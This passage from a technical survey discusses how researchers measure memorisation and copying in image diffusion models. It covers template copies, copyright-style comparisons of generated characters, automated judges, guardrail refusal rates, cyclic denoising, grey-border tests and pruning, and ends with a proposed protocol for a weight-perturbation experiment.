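An output compared with 164 images has more chances of a high score than an output compared with one, so Majhi and Bagchi compared the control outputs with all 164 images too. The outputs from memorised prompts had a median highest similarity of 0.72, while the highest value for any control caption was 0.16.

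They warn, however, that the usual limit on false alarms does not strictly hold here. The control captions describe many subjects, while most candidates show floors. A flooring caption that the model had not memorised might therefore score higher than the controls simply because its outputs would also show furnished rooms with carpets. Captions for other companies' flooring photographs would be better controls. With a gap this large, they would probably not overturn the conclusion, but they might reduce the number of prompts selected.

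*How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) calls a prompt memorised if at least one of 20 outputs has an SSCD similarity above 0.7 to the image paired with the prompt, and normal otherwise. A prompt could therefore count as normal even if every output copied the room in the paired image but changed the floor. If a mitigation were tested on such prompts, there might seem to be no memorisation to reduce.

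The unit can be too broad. If it were "any furnished room", nearly every flooring picture would count as a copy, including entirely new ones. The unit should depend on the question. The owner of the room photograph would want to know about the whole family of pictures, whereas the designer of a carpet would want to know whether that carpet appears in any room.

### Pictures assembled from several sources

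An output can also take its foreground from one training image and its background from another. *Towards Memorization-Free Diffusion Models* (Chen et al.) describes this as part of "reconstructive memory", in which a model reassembles remembered objects and may shift, resize or crop them. The result need not match any training image pixel by pixel.

Somepalli and colleagues explain why a single distance between whole images cannot fully describe an output that combines parts of different training images. Suppose an output contains a car copied from one photograph and a tree copied from an unrelated one. A good copying measure should place the output close to both. But distances obey the triangle inequality, so the distance between the two photographs cannot exceed the sum of their distances to the output. If the photographs are 10 apart, the output must be at least 5 from one of them.

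The ratio test is particularly poor at detecting copied parts. For example, an output might consist of one training photograph with a share f of it replaced by the same region of a second. If the two photographs are a distance D apart and their differences are spread evenly over the frame, the squared distance from the output is fD² to the first and (1 − f)D² to the second. If these are the nearest two training images, the output counts as memorised only if the smaller part takes up at most 10% of the frame under the stricter 1/3 rule, or at most 25% under the looser one. With half of each, the ratio is 1, so the output counts as new even though every pixel comes from a training image.

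To remedy this, Somepalli and colleagues split each image's numerical description into chunks, compare corresponding chunks, and keep the highest similarity. One closely matching part is therefore enough, whereas the tile method of Carlini and colleagues required every part to match. In Somepalli and colleagues' comparison of image-matching networks, DINO with the split comparison had a slightly better average rank than SSCD. However, the split comparison can also give a high score to two pictures that share only one part by chance, such as a patch of plain background.

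In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025) got similar mixtures from ordinary shopping phrases. They combined 108 product names, such as "unisex t-shirt" and "beach towel", with words such as "floral" or "galaxy", and generated 11,400 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Forty-three of the product names led to at least one recognisable template, for a total of 67 templates. Some pictures reproduced the people who had modelled the clothes, although the prompts mentioned only a shirt. One output combined a tattoo from one photograph with hair from another, and other outputs seemed to draw on three photographs.

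Because the usual measures often missed such copies, Yarkoni and colleagues asked 70 volunteers to judge 56 examples. In each question, volunteers saw a source photograph and two outputs from the same prompt, and said which outputs, if any, contained copied elements. Their answers supported the researchers' own judgements. The volunteers came from the researchers' personal networks and saw selected examples, so the study shows that other people can see the copying, but it doesn't measure how common the copying is.

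Yarkoni and colleagues also found copied elements in newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Midjourney 6.1, though fewer and usually less exact. In one case, Stable Diffusion 3.5 no longer reproduced a beach-towel photograph but still drew a person in the same pose. The researchers could recognise the source only because Stable Diffusion 1.4 had reproduced the template more clearly.

To test copying from known source images, they trained Stable Diffusion further on photographs of a coffee mug with changing patterns. The model reproduced whole templates when crude patterns were pasted onto the mug. A second model, trained on realistic product pictures, reproduced individual objects and blended the training scenes, but did not reproduce whole templates. A test that looked only for complete templates would have found no copying in the second model.

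Yarkoni and colleagues also tried the attention-based detector, and the mitigation that goes with it, on template copies from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The detector found 72% of the copies, but only 52% of the pictures it flagged were copies. Without the mitigation, 28 of the 43 product names produced a template copy in at least one of three attempts. With it, 22 still did, and some pictures no longer showed the product requested. They suggest that the mitigation fails because it searches for a safer wording of the whole prompt, while a short phrase such as "wall tapestry" is enough to bring back the template.

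## Characters, styles and other general concepts

A template copy contains part of a training image, but a new picture of a film or game character may not. If someone asks a generator for Super Mario riding a camel, the result may differ greatly from every training image in pose, background and pixels, yet anyone who knows Mario will recognise him. The model has then reproduced a general concept and need not have memorised any particular picture, though the character's owner may still object.

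### What copyright law compares

US courts ask whether two works have "substantial similarity" in the expression that copyright protects. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *CopyJudge* that the owner must also show that the maker had access to the original. Copyright protects the particular way an author has carried out an idea, but not the idea itself, so anyone may draw a plumber or a cartoon mouse.

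One way to separate the two, known from software cases, has three steps. Abstraction breaks a work into elements, from its general theme down to specific details. Filtration removes the elements that nobody owns, such as stock motifs and purely functional features. Comparison then determines how similar the remaining elements are.

Pixel distance can produce both false positives and false negatives. The blue skies that a pixel threshold wrongly flags as copies share almost nothing that copyright protects. Two drawings of Mario in different poses are far apart in pixel distance but share the red cap with its M, the moustache and the blue overalls. Grainy noise leaves these elements in place, so noise that stops a ratio test from detecting a copy would hardly affect the legal comparison unless it hid them.

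*AMCR*, a 2025 framework for assessing copyright risk, compares each output with one protected image supplied by the owner. This method suits a photograph better than a character who appears in thousands of drawings. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) note that courts decide such cases one at a time and that no formula defines infringement.

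Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney over its image generators in a federal court in California. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), a magistrate judge approved an agreement about how Midjourney will hand over its training data on 29 September 2026. The company must copy all images and video used to train versions 4 to 8 of its models into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control. The studios' experts could then count how many pictures of each character the models were trained on, and search for the sources of particular outputs.

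Midjourney has also tried to narrow the case, relying on a Supreme Court ruling that limits internet providers' liability for other people's infringement. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios reply that the ruling still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement.

### Asking for a character without naming him

He et al. tested 50 characters, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu. They used GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images, to classify whether the figure in each output was similar enough for a viewer to recognise it as the existing character. Its classifications were 82.5% accurate. They also measured whether each picture showed the general traits of the request, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse.

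The open model Playground v2.5 produced about 30 of the 50 characters when prompted with their names, and about 24 when prompted with 60-word descriptions that left out the names. Five keywords that often appear next to a character's name in LAION's captions did almost as well as a description, and 20 did better. The two words "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario.

The short prompts are better evidence of what the model has retained. An artist who had never seen Mario might draw something like him from a detailed description of his cap, moustache and overalls, but they would be very unlikely to do so from "videogame, plumber". The details in the model's picture must therefore come from the model, not the prompt.

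He and colleagues then tested two ways to prevent this. In prompt rewriting, a language model turns the request into a more generic description, as OpenAI's DALL·E does. A negative prompt lists things the picture should not show, and the sampling program steers away from them at every step. In these tests, it contained the character's name and ten keywords.

| Prompt | Negative prompt | Characters recognised (of 50) | Fit to the general request |
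|---|---|---|---|
| Name | none | 30.3 | 0.75 |
| Name | name and keywords | 20.7 | 0.72 |
| Rewritten | none | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Rewritten | name and keywords | 4.3 | 0.81 |

Combining the two methods removed most of the characters, and the pictures fitted the general request at least as well as before. A user who asked for a plumber still got one, but usually not Mario. Adding noise to a finished picture could not do this. However, both methods act only while the program is running, so anyone who runs the open model without them gets Mario again.

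Rewriting sometimes failed because the new prompt still contained words that led the model to generate the character. Rewritten prompts that failed contained an average of 0.67 of the character's top five LAION keywords, compared with 0.39 for those that worked.

### How far to trust the judges

Some researchers prefer human evaluators, although people can assess only a limited number of images. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) used evaluators who knew all the characters, because distance scores miss some obvious infringements and because a human judge decides real court cases.

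Liu and colleagues' system, CopyJudge, automates the three legal steps with GPT-4o, another model that can interpret images. GPT-4o first describes the composition, themes and colours of both pictures, then removes the elements that copyright is unlikely to protect. Three copies of the model score the similarity of what remains, receive one another's scores and reasons, and may revise their scores over up to five rounds. Another copy gives the final score. The judges also receive examples scored by people.

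Liu and colleagues tested the system on ten cartoon characters and ten artworks. For each, they hand-picked one infringing and one non-infringing picture from each of three generators, giving 60 pictures of characters and 60 of artworks. They also used 4,000 pairs from D-Rep, a collection in which people had scored the similarity of real and generated images from 0 to 5. Liu and colleagues counted a score of 4 or more as infringement.

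| Measure | Correct on characters | Correct on artworks | Correct on D-Rep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 51.7% | 50.0% | 27.4% |
| SSCD | 58.3% | 90.0% | 43.7% |
| PDF-Emb, trained on D-Rep | 61.7% | 81.7% | 79.9% |
| CopyJudge | 91.7% | 93.3% | 75.7% |

Guessing would be right half the time on the characters and artworks. Pixel distance did no better, because no threshold separated the two groups. SSCD did well on artworks and badly on characters, as one would expect, because it was trained to recognise versions of the same picture and a character, unlike an artwork, can appear in many different pictures.

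CopyJudge's 91.7% means 55 of 60 pictures, and the hand selection probably left out most doubtful cases. On D-Rep, CopyJudge did much worse and was right 75.7% of the time. The scores of the weakest measures there imply that only about 27% of the pairs were infringing, so labelling every pair as non-infringing would have been right about 73% of the time. That approach would have found none of the infringing pairs, though, while CopyJudge found many.

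The three legal steps also raised accuracy by less than one might expect, from 73.7% for GPT-4o alone to 76.5% on 200 of these pairs. The full system reached 78.5%.

Liu and colleagues also used CopyJudge to rewrite prompts until the infringement score fell. The average score for cartoon characters dropped from 0.81 to 0.45. But CopyJudge was used both to guide the rewriting and to measure the result, so some of the drop may come from pictures that it wrongly scored as less infringing. A different judge, or people, would need to confirm the improvement.

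### Fourteen generators in 2026

In the largest recent comparison, *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) at Sony sent 1,809 prompts to 14 widely used models in March 2026. The prompts concerned 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. Some prompts named the subject, and others only described it. For most models, 30% to 45% of prompts produced a picture containing something that the researchers' automatic detector recognised.

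The services' refusal rates ranged from about 1% of prompts for Stability AI's models to about 50% for Amazon's Titan Image G2. Amazon's two models and Runway's refused nearly every prompt that named a character or celebrity, but seldom refused prompts for logos. The three open models that the researchers ran themselves did not refuse any prompts.

Hoag and colleagues divide by all prompts, including refused ones, so refusals lower the reported rate. If a service refuses half of the prompts and 20% of all prompts lead to a recognisable character, then 40% of the pictures it makes contain one. The 20% figure describes what users can obtain, while the 40% figure is a better guide to the model behind the filter.

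The detector was right on only 67.7% of a separate set of 14,809 labelled images. The published scores imply that it flagged about 86% of the images that showed the intended character, person or logo, and nearly half of those that did not. Some of the flags in the second group may have been correct, because the detector looked for any protected item and the labels covered only the intended one. The 30% to 45% range is still a rough estimate. The comparison between models is more reliable, since the same detector was used for all of them.

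### Chance overlap and copied parts

None of these tests shows whether a model has learned what a character looks like or is reusing pieces of particular drawings. Telling the two apart requires knowing how often a model that copied nothing would produce parts of a training image by chance. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, worked this out for artificial data in which they knew every possible part.

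The data are strings of symbols built from nested parts, much as a face contains eyes and an eye contains an iris. Each string begins as one of six symbols. In each round, rules replace every symbol with a pair, so after four rounds the string has 16 symbols. Each symbol has four permitted replacements, and building a string takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 replacements, so there are 6 × 4¹⁵, or about 6.4 billion, valid strings. The diffusion model trained on 20,000 of them.

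With such data, identifying copies requires no distance or threshold. A generated string is valid if it follows the rules, and it is a copy if it appears in the training set. Because there are so many possible strings, a model that had learned only the rules would almost never produce a training string by accident.

Parts are harder to judge because there are far fewer of them. Suppose the rules allow 1,000 versions of some part and 400 of them appear in the training set. A model that chose fairly among all 1,000 would produce a training version 40% of the time without copying anything. The researchers call this share f. They then imagine a model that copies a part from the training set with probability λ and otherwise chooses fairly. Among N valid parts that it generates, the expected number that appear in the training set is

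C = N(λ + (1 − λ)f),

and solving for λ gives

λ = (C − Nf) / (N(1 − f)).

If the model generates 500 such parts and 350 are in the training set, fair choice would account for 200 of them. The estimate is then λ = (350 − 200)/(500 − 200) = 0.5, as if the model had copied half of the parts. The formula counts any excess as copying, even if it arises because the model favours some versions over others.

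Early in training, the model learned the rules and produced new valid strings. Later, λ rose for small parts before the model copied any whole strings.

The researchers had also made some replacements more common than others. The model copied common parts first, and it copied strings made of common parts earlier than strings made of rare ones. Every training string occurred only once, so removing duplicates would not have prevented this. As copying began, the model also produced common parts more often than they occurred in the training data, which the researchers call "slop".

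A model trained on photographs showed a similar order. Its training set was 10,000 celebrity faces labelled with 40 attributes, such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick", and it reproduced faces with common combinations of attributes earlier than faces with rare ones. Calculating λ requires a list of all the parts and the ways they may combine, which was not available for the faces.

This seems to conflict with Merger and Goldt's finding that outputs count as memorised more often where training images are isolated. But the two studies measure different things, since a face with common attributes can still be far from other photographs in pixel space. The result on strings also counts exact matches, so it avoids the ratio test's possible bias towards isolated images.

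By the same reasoning, a model has learned a character such as Mario if it draws him in new poses about as often as it would by choosing fairly among possible poses, and has memorised pictures of him if it keeps returning to poses from its training images. Mario's owner could object in either case, so a low λ would not settle a copyright claim.

### How many pictures a model needs

A model should get better at imitating a person's face or an artist's style as the number of training images showing it grows. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) looked for the number of images at which Stable Diffusion begins to produce recognisable imitations. The ideal experiment would train many models with different numbers of pictures of the same person. They estimated that this could cost about $10 million for one person or style, so they compared different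 people and styles within existing models instead.

The researchers chose 400 names for each of four groups and estimated how many training images showed each person or style. They then generated 1,000 pictures per name and used networks specialised in faces or artistic style to measure how closely the pictures resembled the training images. Finally, they sorted the names by number of training images and used a standard statistical method to find where the average similarity first jumped.

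| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical art styles | Modern art styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

The paper summarises the range as 200 to 600 images and concludes that models cannot imitate anything with fewer than 200, but three of its own figures are below 200. The method also finds a jump in an average, so the threshold is not guaranteed to hold for a particular person.

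People mostly agreed with the automatic scores. Fifteen participants rated pictures of 40 celebrities, half above the estimated cut-off and half below. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the face scores and agreed with the cut-off in 82.5% of cases. For art, one expert judged 20 styles and agreed on 95%.

Counting the images of a person is also difficult, and a count of captions can be badly misleading about any one person. The model imitated the actor Thandiwe Newton well although she seemed to have only 172 images, but she appears in another 12,177 under the name Thandie Newton. The model imitated Cacee Cobb poorly despite 706 images, but she was alone in only six of them.

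*Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists* (2023) tested whether Stable Diffusion's imitations could be matched to the right artist. For 63 of 70 artists, the artist's real work was significantly closer to the model's imitations of that artist than to its imitations of others. When the researchers assigned the real works at random, an average of 16 of the 70 artists still passed. The significance test was evidently too lenient, but the gap between 63 and 16 is large. Copyright generally does not protect style alone, so a successful imitation may harm an artist's livelihood without infringing.

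When a model learns to imitate a person from several hundred photographs, removing any one of them from the training set would usually hardly change its portraits, but removing all of them would probably end the imitation. If memorisation means retaining particular examples, this is learning rather than memorisation, and differential privacy for single images does not prevent it. The person shown in all the images, or the company that owns them, may still reasonably care about their combined effect.

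### The same problem in text

Researchers studying language models must also decide what counts as copying. A filter that blocks exact matches with the training text still lets through a passage with a few words changed. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, likewise criticise exact-match tests because they would count a paraphrase of a copyrighted work as new. CopyBench, a benchmark for language models, therefore scores copied events and copied characters separately from copied wording. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) uses ten automatic evaluators based on EU copyright law and the study of narrative. Their scores were mostly stable, but varied more for character similarity and pastiche. The researchers wrote the test pairs themselves and present the results as evidence of consistent measurement, not of legal validity.

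### Does testing for concepts punish learning?

Image generators are meant to draw what the user asks for, so a model that draws Superman on request is working as intended. A test that counts this as memorisation will give the worst scores to the models that learned most. Hoag and colleagues found recognisable content 1.7 times as often for popular subjects as for less popular ones, but this would happen whether models copy popular images or learn popular subjects better.

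One reply is to compare the outputs with held-out images, as the swap test does. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, do this with DINOv2, the network for describing image content. They measure the average similarity between the model's predictions of the finished image during generation and the 20 nearest training images of the same class. They then subtract the average similarity to the 20 nearest held-out images of that class. A positive difference means the predictions are closer to, for example, the deer the model trained on than to other deer.

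The difference grew with longer training and larger models, while similarity to the held-out images did not fall. The models therefore still produced good examples of each class, but these increasingly resembled the training images. Measuring similarity to the training set alone could not have separated these two effects.

Comparing a model's outputs with both training and held-out images can show whether the model favours particular training images. This works for deer because no one owns the general look of a deer. It works less well for Mario, because held-out pictures of Mario also show his cap, moustache and overalls. The outputs of a model that had learned him perfectly would resemble both groups equally, so the model would pass even though every output showed the protected character. Determining who owns the shared features requires a different comparison.

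Works that people made independently can provide a baseline for judging similarity. Mukherjee and Chang measured the distance from each of 2,500 human artworks to its nearest neighbour in the same style, and set their threshold so that only 1% of the human works were closer. They applied this threshold to 2,500 outputs from each of two generators, using three measures of similarity. If the outputs had been like independent human works, each measure should have flagged about 25 per generator. In total, the three measures flagged no outputs from Stable Diffusion and seven from an older model, and all seven showed different subjects from the paintings they matched.

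The idea is sound, since it allows a generator as much resemblance as human artists have to one another, but the result is weaker evidence that the generators do not copy. Mukherjee and Chang compared the outputs with 2,500 artworks, while Stable Diffusion trained on billions of images, so a copy of any other work could have gone undetected. The number of flags was also well below the expected 25, which suggests that the outputs were generally further from the human works than those works were from each other, so a few copies could remain below the threshold.

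Their main test compares whole collections of pictures, and it showed clear differences between human and AI-generated art. They take this as evidence that generators do more than reproduce their training data. But when they added noise to 200 human paintings in each of three styles, the test also distinguished the noisy paintings from the originals if the noise was strong enough. A generator that produced only very grainy copies of paintings could therefore pass as a distinct source of new art.

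For a character, the comparison would need pictures by artists who were given the same request but had never seen the original. Few such artists exist for Mario, but a second model trained without pictures of him could take their place, much as Yin and colleagues trained models with and without ten photographs. If "videogame, plumber" produced a red cap with an M only in the model trained on pictures of him, those details would have come from the pictures and not from the general idea of a plumber.

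## Tests that look for the training image behind a degraded output

Diffusion models remove noise, so a tester can use one to clean a grainy output before comparing it with the training images. Other tests examine how a model behaves around a particular photograph, whether or not it appears in any output.

### Cyclic denoising

In *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026) used cyclic denoising, which repeatedly adds and removes noise, to raise a face model's memorisation rate from 0.1% to over 30%. They apply the ratio test after the model has removed the visible noise, so the test receives the kind of clean picture Yoon and colleagues designed it for.

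The face model's rate passed 30% when each round added noise of about 43 grey levels, if its pixel values had the usual scale. The rate hardly rose with about 260 grey levels, slightly more than the full range from black to white, because the pictures changed too much between rounds to settle. The technique also recovered training images from a model trained on 8,192 CIFAR-10 photographs, at a stage when none of the model's ordinary outputs counted as memorised.

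A step in the researchers' proof suggests that grain on the first picture does little harm. Suppose a model has memorised its training set perfectly, and a round starts from a picture x near the training image xᵢ. The chance that the round ends at a different training image is at most

½ Σⱼ exp[−dⱼ²/(8q) + (xⱼ − xᵢ)·(x − xᵢ)/(2q)],

where the sum runs over the other training images xⱼ, dⱼ is the distance from xᵢ to xⱼ, and q is the variance of the noise added in the round. The error in the starting picture, x − xᵢ, matters only as far as it points towards another training image, and random grain hardly does.

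For example, take a copy with 51 grey levels of noise, which counts as new even under the loosest ratio rule. Suppose 1,000 other photographs all lie at a distance of 10 from the source, and the round adds noise with a standard deviation equal to the full range from black to white. The average chance of missing the source is then at most about 0.3%.

Under cyclic denoising, a model that had memorised its training set perfectly would turn any starting picture into a training image, even a photograph it had never seen, so recovering a training image from an output doesn't prove that the output was a copy. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, one run reached a training image after 70 rounds from a starting picture that looked nothing like it. The method is better evidence about the model than about the output. To test outputs, one could count how many return to their nearest training image within a round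 or two, and compare that with the count for held-out images given the same noise.

A run can also settle on something that isn't a training image. With weak noise, 50.9% of runs on an early version of the CIFAR-10 model settled on stripes, nearly plain colours or other pictures that matched no single photograph. The share fell to 16.0% and then 0.98% as training continued. Without access to the training set, a tester can see that a run has settled but can't tell whether the result is a copy.

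Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, had already used the technique on Stable Diffusion 1.4 without a prompt. One run of 10,000 rounds started from an unrelated photograph and settled on an image of a living room with a yellow chair for over 2,000 rounds, then moved to a different room with a white sofa. A reverse image search found near-duplicates of both rooms on shopping sites, where sellers paste different artworks onto the same wall.

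They also separate image content from a general concept by running the rounds with a prompt until the picture settles, then continuing without the prompt. With the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", which triggers a known memorised portrait, four of five runs kept the portrait for all 1,000 further rounds. With "Abbey Road album cover", the pictures resembled the cover without matching it, and they dissolved within a few rounds after the prompt was removed. A lasting picture is good evidence of memorisation, but dissolving is only weak evidence against it because some memorised images are also unstable.

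Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, describe a similar stability within a single generation. They define a memorisation basin as a region from which generation always ends in a memorised image, despite disturbances of up to a fixed size at every remaining step. A small change to the weights also disturbs every step, so such basins could explain why the altered models of Gegenfurtner and colleagues kept producing the same photographs with noise on top. Later steps would correct the early disturbances, but the last ones would remain as grain because no steps follow to correct them.

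Cyclic denoising takes a lot of computation for the improvement it brings in detecting memorised prompts. Verma and colleagues tested it on 500 memorised and 2,000 ordinary prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4. With 1% of the ordinary prompts wrongly flagged, the share of memorised prompts detected rose from 52.6% before the first round to 86.6% after 60 rounds. The one-step detector of Wen and colleagues reached 83.8% on the same prompts and separated the two groups better overall.

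### Random grey borders

In *SolidMark*, Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025) prepare for the test before training by putting a plain grey border around each training image, with its brightness chosen at random between 0 (black) and 1 (white). After training, they give the model the image without its border and have it fill the border in. The right grey can't be inferred from the picture, so a model that repeatedly gets it right must have stored something about that particular image.

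The model's answer is the average brightness of the border it draws, and averaging removes most pixel noise. A border 16 pixels wide around a 64 × 64 picture has 5,120 pixels, so independent noise of 33 grey levels would move their average by only about half a grey level. The strictest tolerance Kriplani and colleagues use, 0.005, is a little over one grey level. A random change of weights can also shift the brightness of the whole border, and averaging doesn't remove that shift.

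Guessing produces many correct answers. If the true grey and the model's answer are both random, they fall within δ of each other with probability 2δ − δ², or 19% for δ = 0.1. A model that always outputs mid-grey is correct slightly more often, with probability 2δ. The table compares these rates with two published results, one for a model trained on faces and one for Stable Diffusion 2.1 after further training on 5,000 web images.

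| Tolerance δ | Face model, hits in 5,000 | Stable Diffusion 2.1, hits in 5,000 | Random answers | Always mid-grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 924 | 1,085 | 950 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 466 | 557 | 488 | 500 |
| 0.005 | 37 | 68 | 50 | 50 |

The face model had about as many hits as guessing would have produced, though Kriplani and colleagues present those hits as memorised images. Stable Diffusion scored slightly above chance.

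This weakens their most striking result, which is that the prompt-based mitigations of Somepalli and colleagues, such as adding random tokens and numbers, did not meaningfully reduce memorisation when re-tested. Their percentages imply about 1,067, 549 and 55 hits before any mitigation. Even a perfect mitigation would have lowered the first count by only 6% to 11%, because there was little memorisation to remove. The conclusion is still plausible, but for a different reason. Adding random words to a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, and in this test the picture itself is the cue.

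The method works only for models whose makers added the borders in training, so it can't test a model that is already public. It would suit the weight experiment, where researchers train a small model themselves. They could train the model on 1,000 bordered photographs until it scored far above chance on the borders, then change the weights and test it again. If the altered model still produced the right greys, it would hold information about individual photographs, however noisy its outputs looked.

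### Searching for a starting noise

Inversion starts from a photograph and searches for initial noise from which the model would generate it. Finding such noise is little evidence of memorisation, because people routinely use inversion to edit their own pictures, which the model has never seen. Ma, Li and colleagues (2024), in *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models*, therefore measure how unusual the noise has to be.

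They look for a whole bell curve of starting noise, with a mean μ and standard deviation σ for each value, such that every draw from it produces the photograph. Ordinary generation uses a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is the smallest distance they can find between the two, measured as

½ Σ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1).

A score of zero would mean that ordinary noise always leads to the photograph, and lower scores mean stronger memorisation. For a CIFAR-10-sized picture, the score would be about 977 if the model produced the photograph only from noise whose 3,072 values each had a standard deviation of 0.5. The search balances reproducing the photograph against staying close to ordinary noise, and adjusts that balance as it runs. If no bell curve of noise reproduces the photograph, the score is infinite.

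Ma and colleagues report that the score identifies heavily memorised images, both in text-guided models and in models without prompts. It needs neither the original caption nor millions of outputs, and it works even for an image that the model has not yet been seen to copy. Its weakness with a noisy model is that it relies on SSCD to check whether each draw "produces the photograph". If grain lowered SSCD similarity enough, the search would fail and the photograph would seem safe. A tester would have to clean the outputs first or adjust the threshold to allow for the grain.

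### Counting the ways an output can vary

The geometric measure of Ross and colleagues is local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways a picture can vary slightly. Kim and Lee explain that a low number can have two causes. One is overfitting, where the model's pictures vary in fewer ways than real ones do. The other is that real pictures also vary little at that point, and the model has learned this correctly. Ross and colleagues attribute the low number for duplicated photographs to the second cause, because a training set with a thousand copies of one picture really does vary little there. Kim and Lee disagree because duplicates reflect how someone collected the data rather than how such pictures naturally vary.

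Random grain stops a simple count of the ways a picture can vary from revealing memorisation, but a count that considers the size of each variation can still work. Suppose a model's pictures close to one picture of a deer can vary in 20 ways, such as pose and lighting, and each typically moves the picture by a distance of 1. A memorised deer can't vary at all. With 16 grey levels of grain, both can vary in 3,072 ways, but the grain moves the picture by only about 0.06 in any one direction. Counting only the variations larger than 0.3 gives 20 for the first deer and 0 for the memorised one, the same as without grain.

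If the tester doesn't know how strong the grain is, they can repeat the count at several cut-offs. Grain would show up as a sudden jump in the count, from a few variations to thousands. This method works only while the grain is weaker than the real variations, so it would miss a subtle change of lighting under heavy grain.

### Photographs that remain after pruning

Di and colleagues found that switching off a few neurons, or removing 1% of the weights, eliminated most verbatim copies from Stable Diffusion 1.4. In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) tested whether two such methods remove the photographs from the model or only break their link to the known captions. They searched for other inputs that would make the treated models generate the same images. An image counted as memorised if at least one of ten outputs had an SSCD similarity to it above 0.7.

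| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Memorised, original caption | Memorised, other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 98% | not reported |
| Selected neurons switched off | 20% | 99% |
| 1% of weights removed | 0% | 72% |
| Untreated, images it had not memorised | 0% | 0% |

The last row matters because a long enough search can make a model generate almost any image. Kowalczuk and colleagues therefore kept the search too short to reproduce images the model had not memorised. Reproducing arbitrary images took a search about ten times as long. Both methods failed in the same way on Stable Diffusion 2.

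The researchers conclude that no small group of weights holds a memorised photograph. Different inputs that produced the same photograph activated the network in different ways, and the pruning methods chose different weights to remove. Removing 10% of the weights instead of 1% did get rid of the photographs but badly damaged the model.

They address this by retraining all the weights. They collect inputs that make the model reproduce each photograph, then train it to respond to those inputs with pictures of a similar subject that differ in detail. During training they keep searching for new inputs and treat those the same way. They also train on ordinary captioned images to preserve the model's general ability. Afterwards, the same kind of search recovered only 2% of the photographs, though a different kind might recover more. Image quality improved slightly. Training a small add-on instead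 of the whole model did not work.

A model with unchanged weights can produce either a copy or a new image, depending on when guidance starts. Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization*, delayed the point at which the prompt's guidance begins. In one example, starting it at a certain step produced the memorised image, and starting it one step later produced a new one.

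### A protocol for the weight experiment

We propose the protocol below to test whether the random weight changes made by Gegenfurtner and colleagues did more than add noise to copies of training images.

The first step is to compare the altered model with plain noise of the same strength. Subtracting the original model's output from the altered model's output for the same starting noise leaves an image that contains both grain and any change of content. Neighbouring pixels in this image share most of a change in content, but their grain is nearly independent. The grain's standard deviation is therefore roughly that of the difference between neighbouring pixels, divided by √2. Adding Gaussian noise of this strength to the original outputs and recalculating their memorisation rate gives the rate to compare with the altered model's.

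Matching the noise to the whole difference between the outputs would be a mistake. If the altered model had drawn an entirely new picture, that difference would be about as large as the distance between photographs, and noise of that size is enough by itself to stop both 1/3 rules from detecting copies. Both rates would be near zero, and the altered model would appear to have only added noise.

Suppose the grain comes to 20 grey levels. Under the looser 1/3 rule, a copy with typical spacing is counted as new only if the grain exceeds about 31 levels, so the noisy originals should keep most of their 90% rate. If an altered model with the same grain had a rate of 30%, the grain alone would not explain the difference. If the altered model's noise comes in blotches, a second comparison set should have blotches of the same size, because they obscure an image more than fine grain does.

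The tester should also draw more sets of altered weights. A hundred sets with 20 images each would need only twice as many images as the original experiment and would show much more clearly how the result varies between draws.

The second step is to denoise the altered outputs and the noisy originals with a model that never trained on the 1,000 photographs. A model that had trained on them might fill in a memorised photograph where the output no longer showed one. CIFAR-10 has 49,000 other photographs to train on, excluding any near-duplicates of the 1,000. The denoiser should produce a single estimate of the clean picture, since a full generation run could add new detail.

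If denoising reduced 33 grey levels of grain to an error of 12, a copy with typical spacing would again count as memorised under both rules. Denoising also blurs images, which can make a copy count as new, but the blur should affect both sets alike if their noise is similar.

### Checking SSCD before using it

The third step uses SSCD similarity, which first needs its own test. Pizzi and colleagues suggest that the heavy blur in SSCD's training makes it less sensitive to fine noise, but we can't infer from this how fast the similarity falls as Gaussian noise increases.

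Their reasoning may not hold for CIFAR-10. Its pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and a tester would normally enlarge them before using SSCD. Enlarging them sevenfold turns each speck of noise into a blotch seven pixels wide, so the noise is no longer fine. Kriplani and colleagues also advise using SSCD only on collections that resemble its training data, such as LAION or ImageNet.

The tester should add 8, 16, 33 and 51 grey levels of noise to real photographs, enlarge them, and record how similar each is to its clean original and to the closest other photograph. If the two similarities are about the same at 33 grey levels, a low similarity score for an altered output with that much noise can't be used to judge whether the output was copied.

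The usual threshold of 0.5 has no special meaning for such small pictures either. It is safer to calculate the nearest-neighbour fraction with SSCD similarity instead of pixel distance, using the 1,000 training photographs and 1,000 held-out images. The fraction should be about one half for new pictures and close to 1 for recognisable copies.

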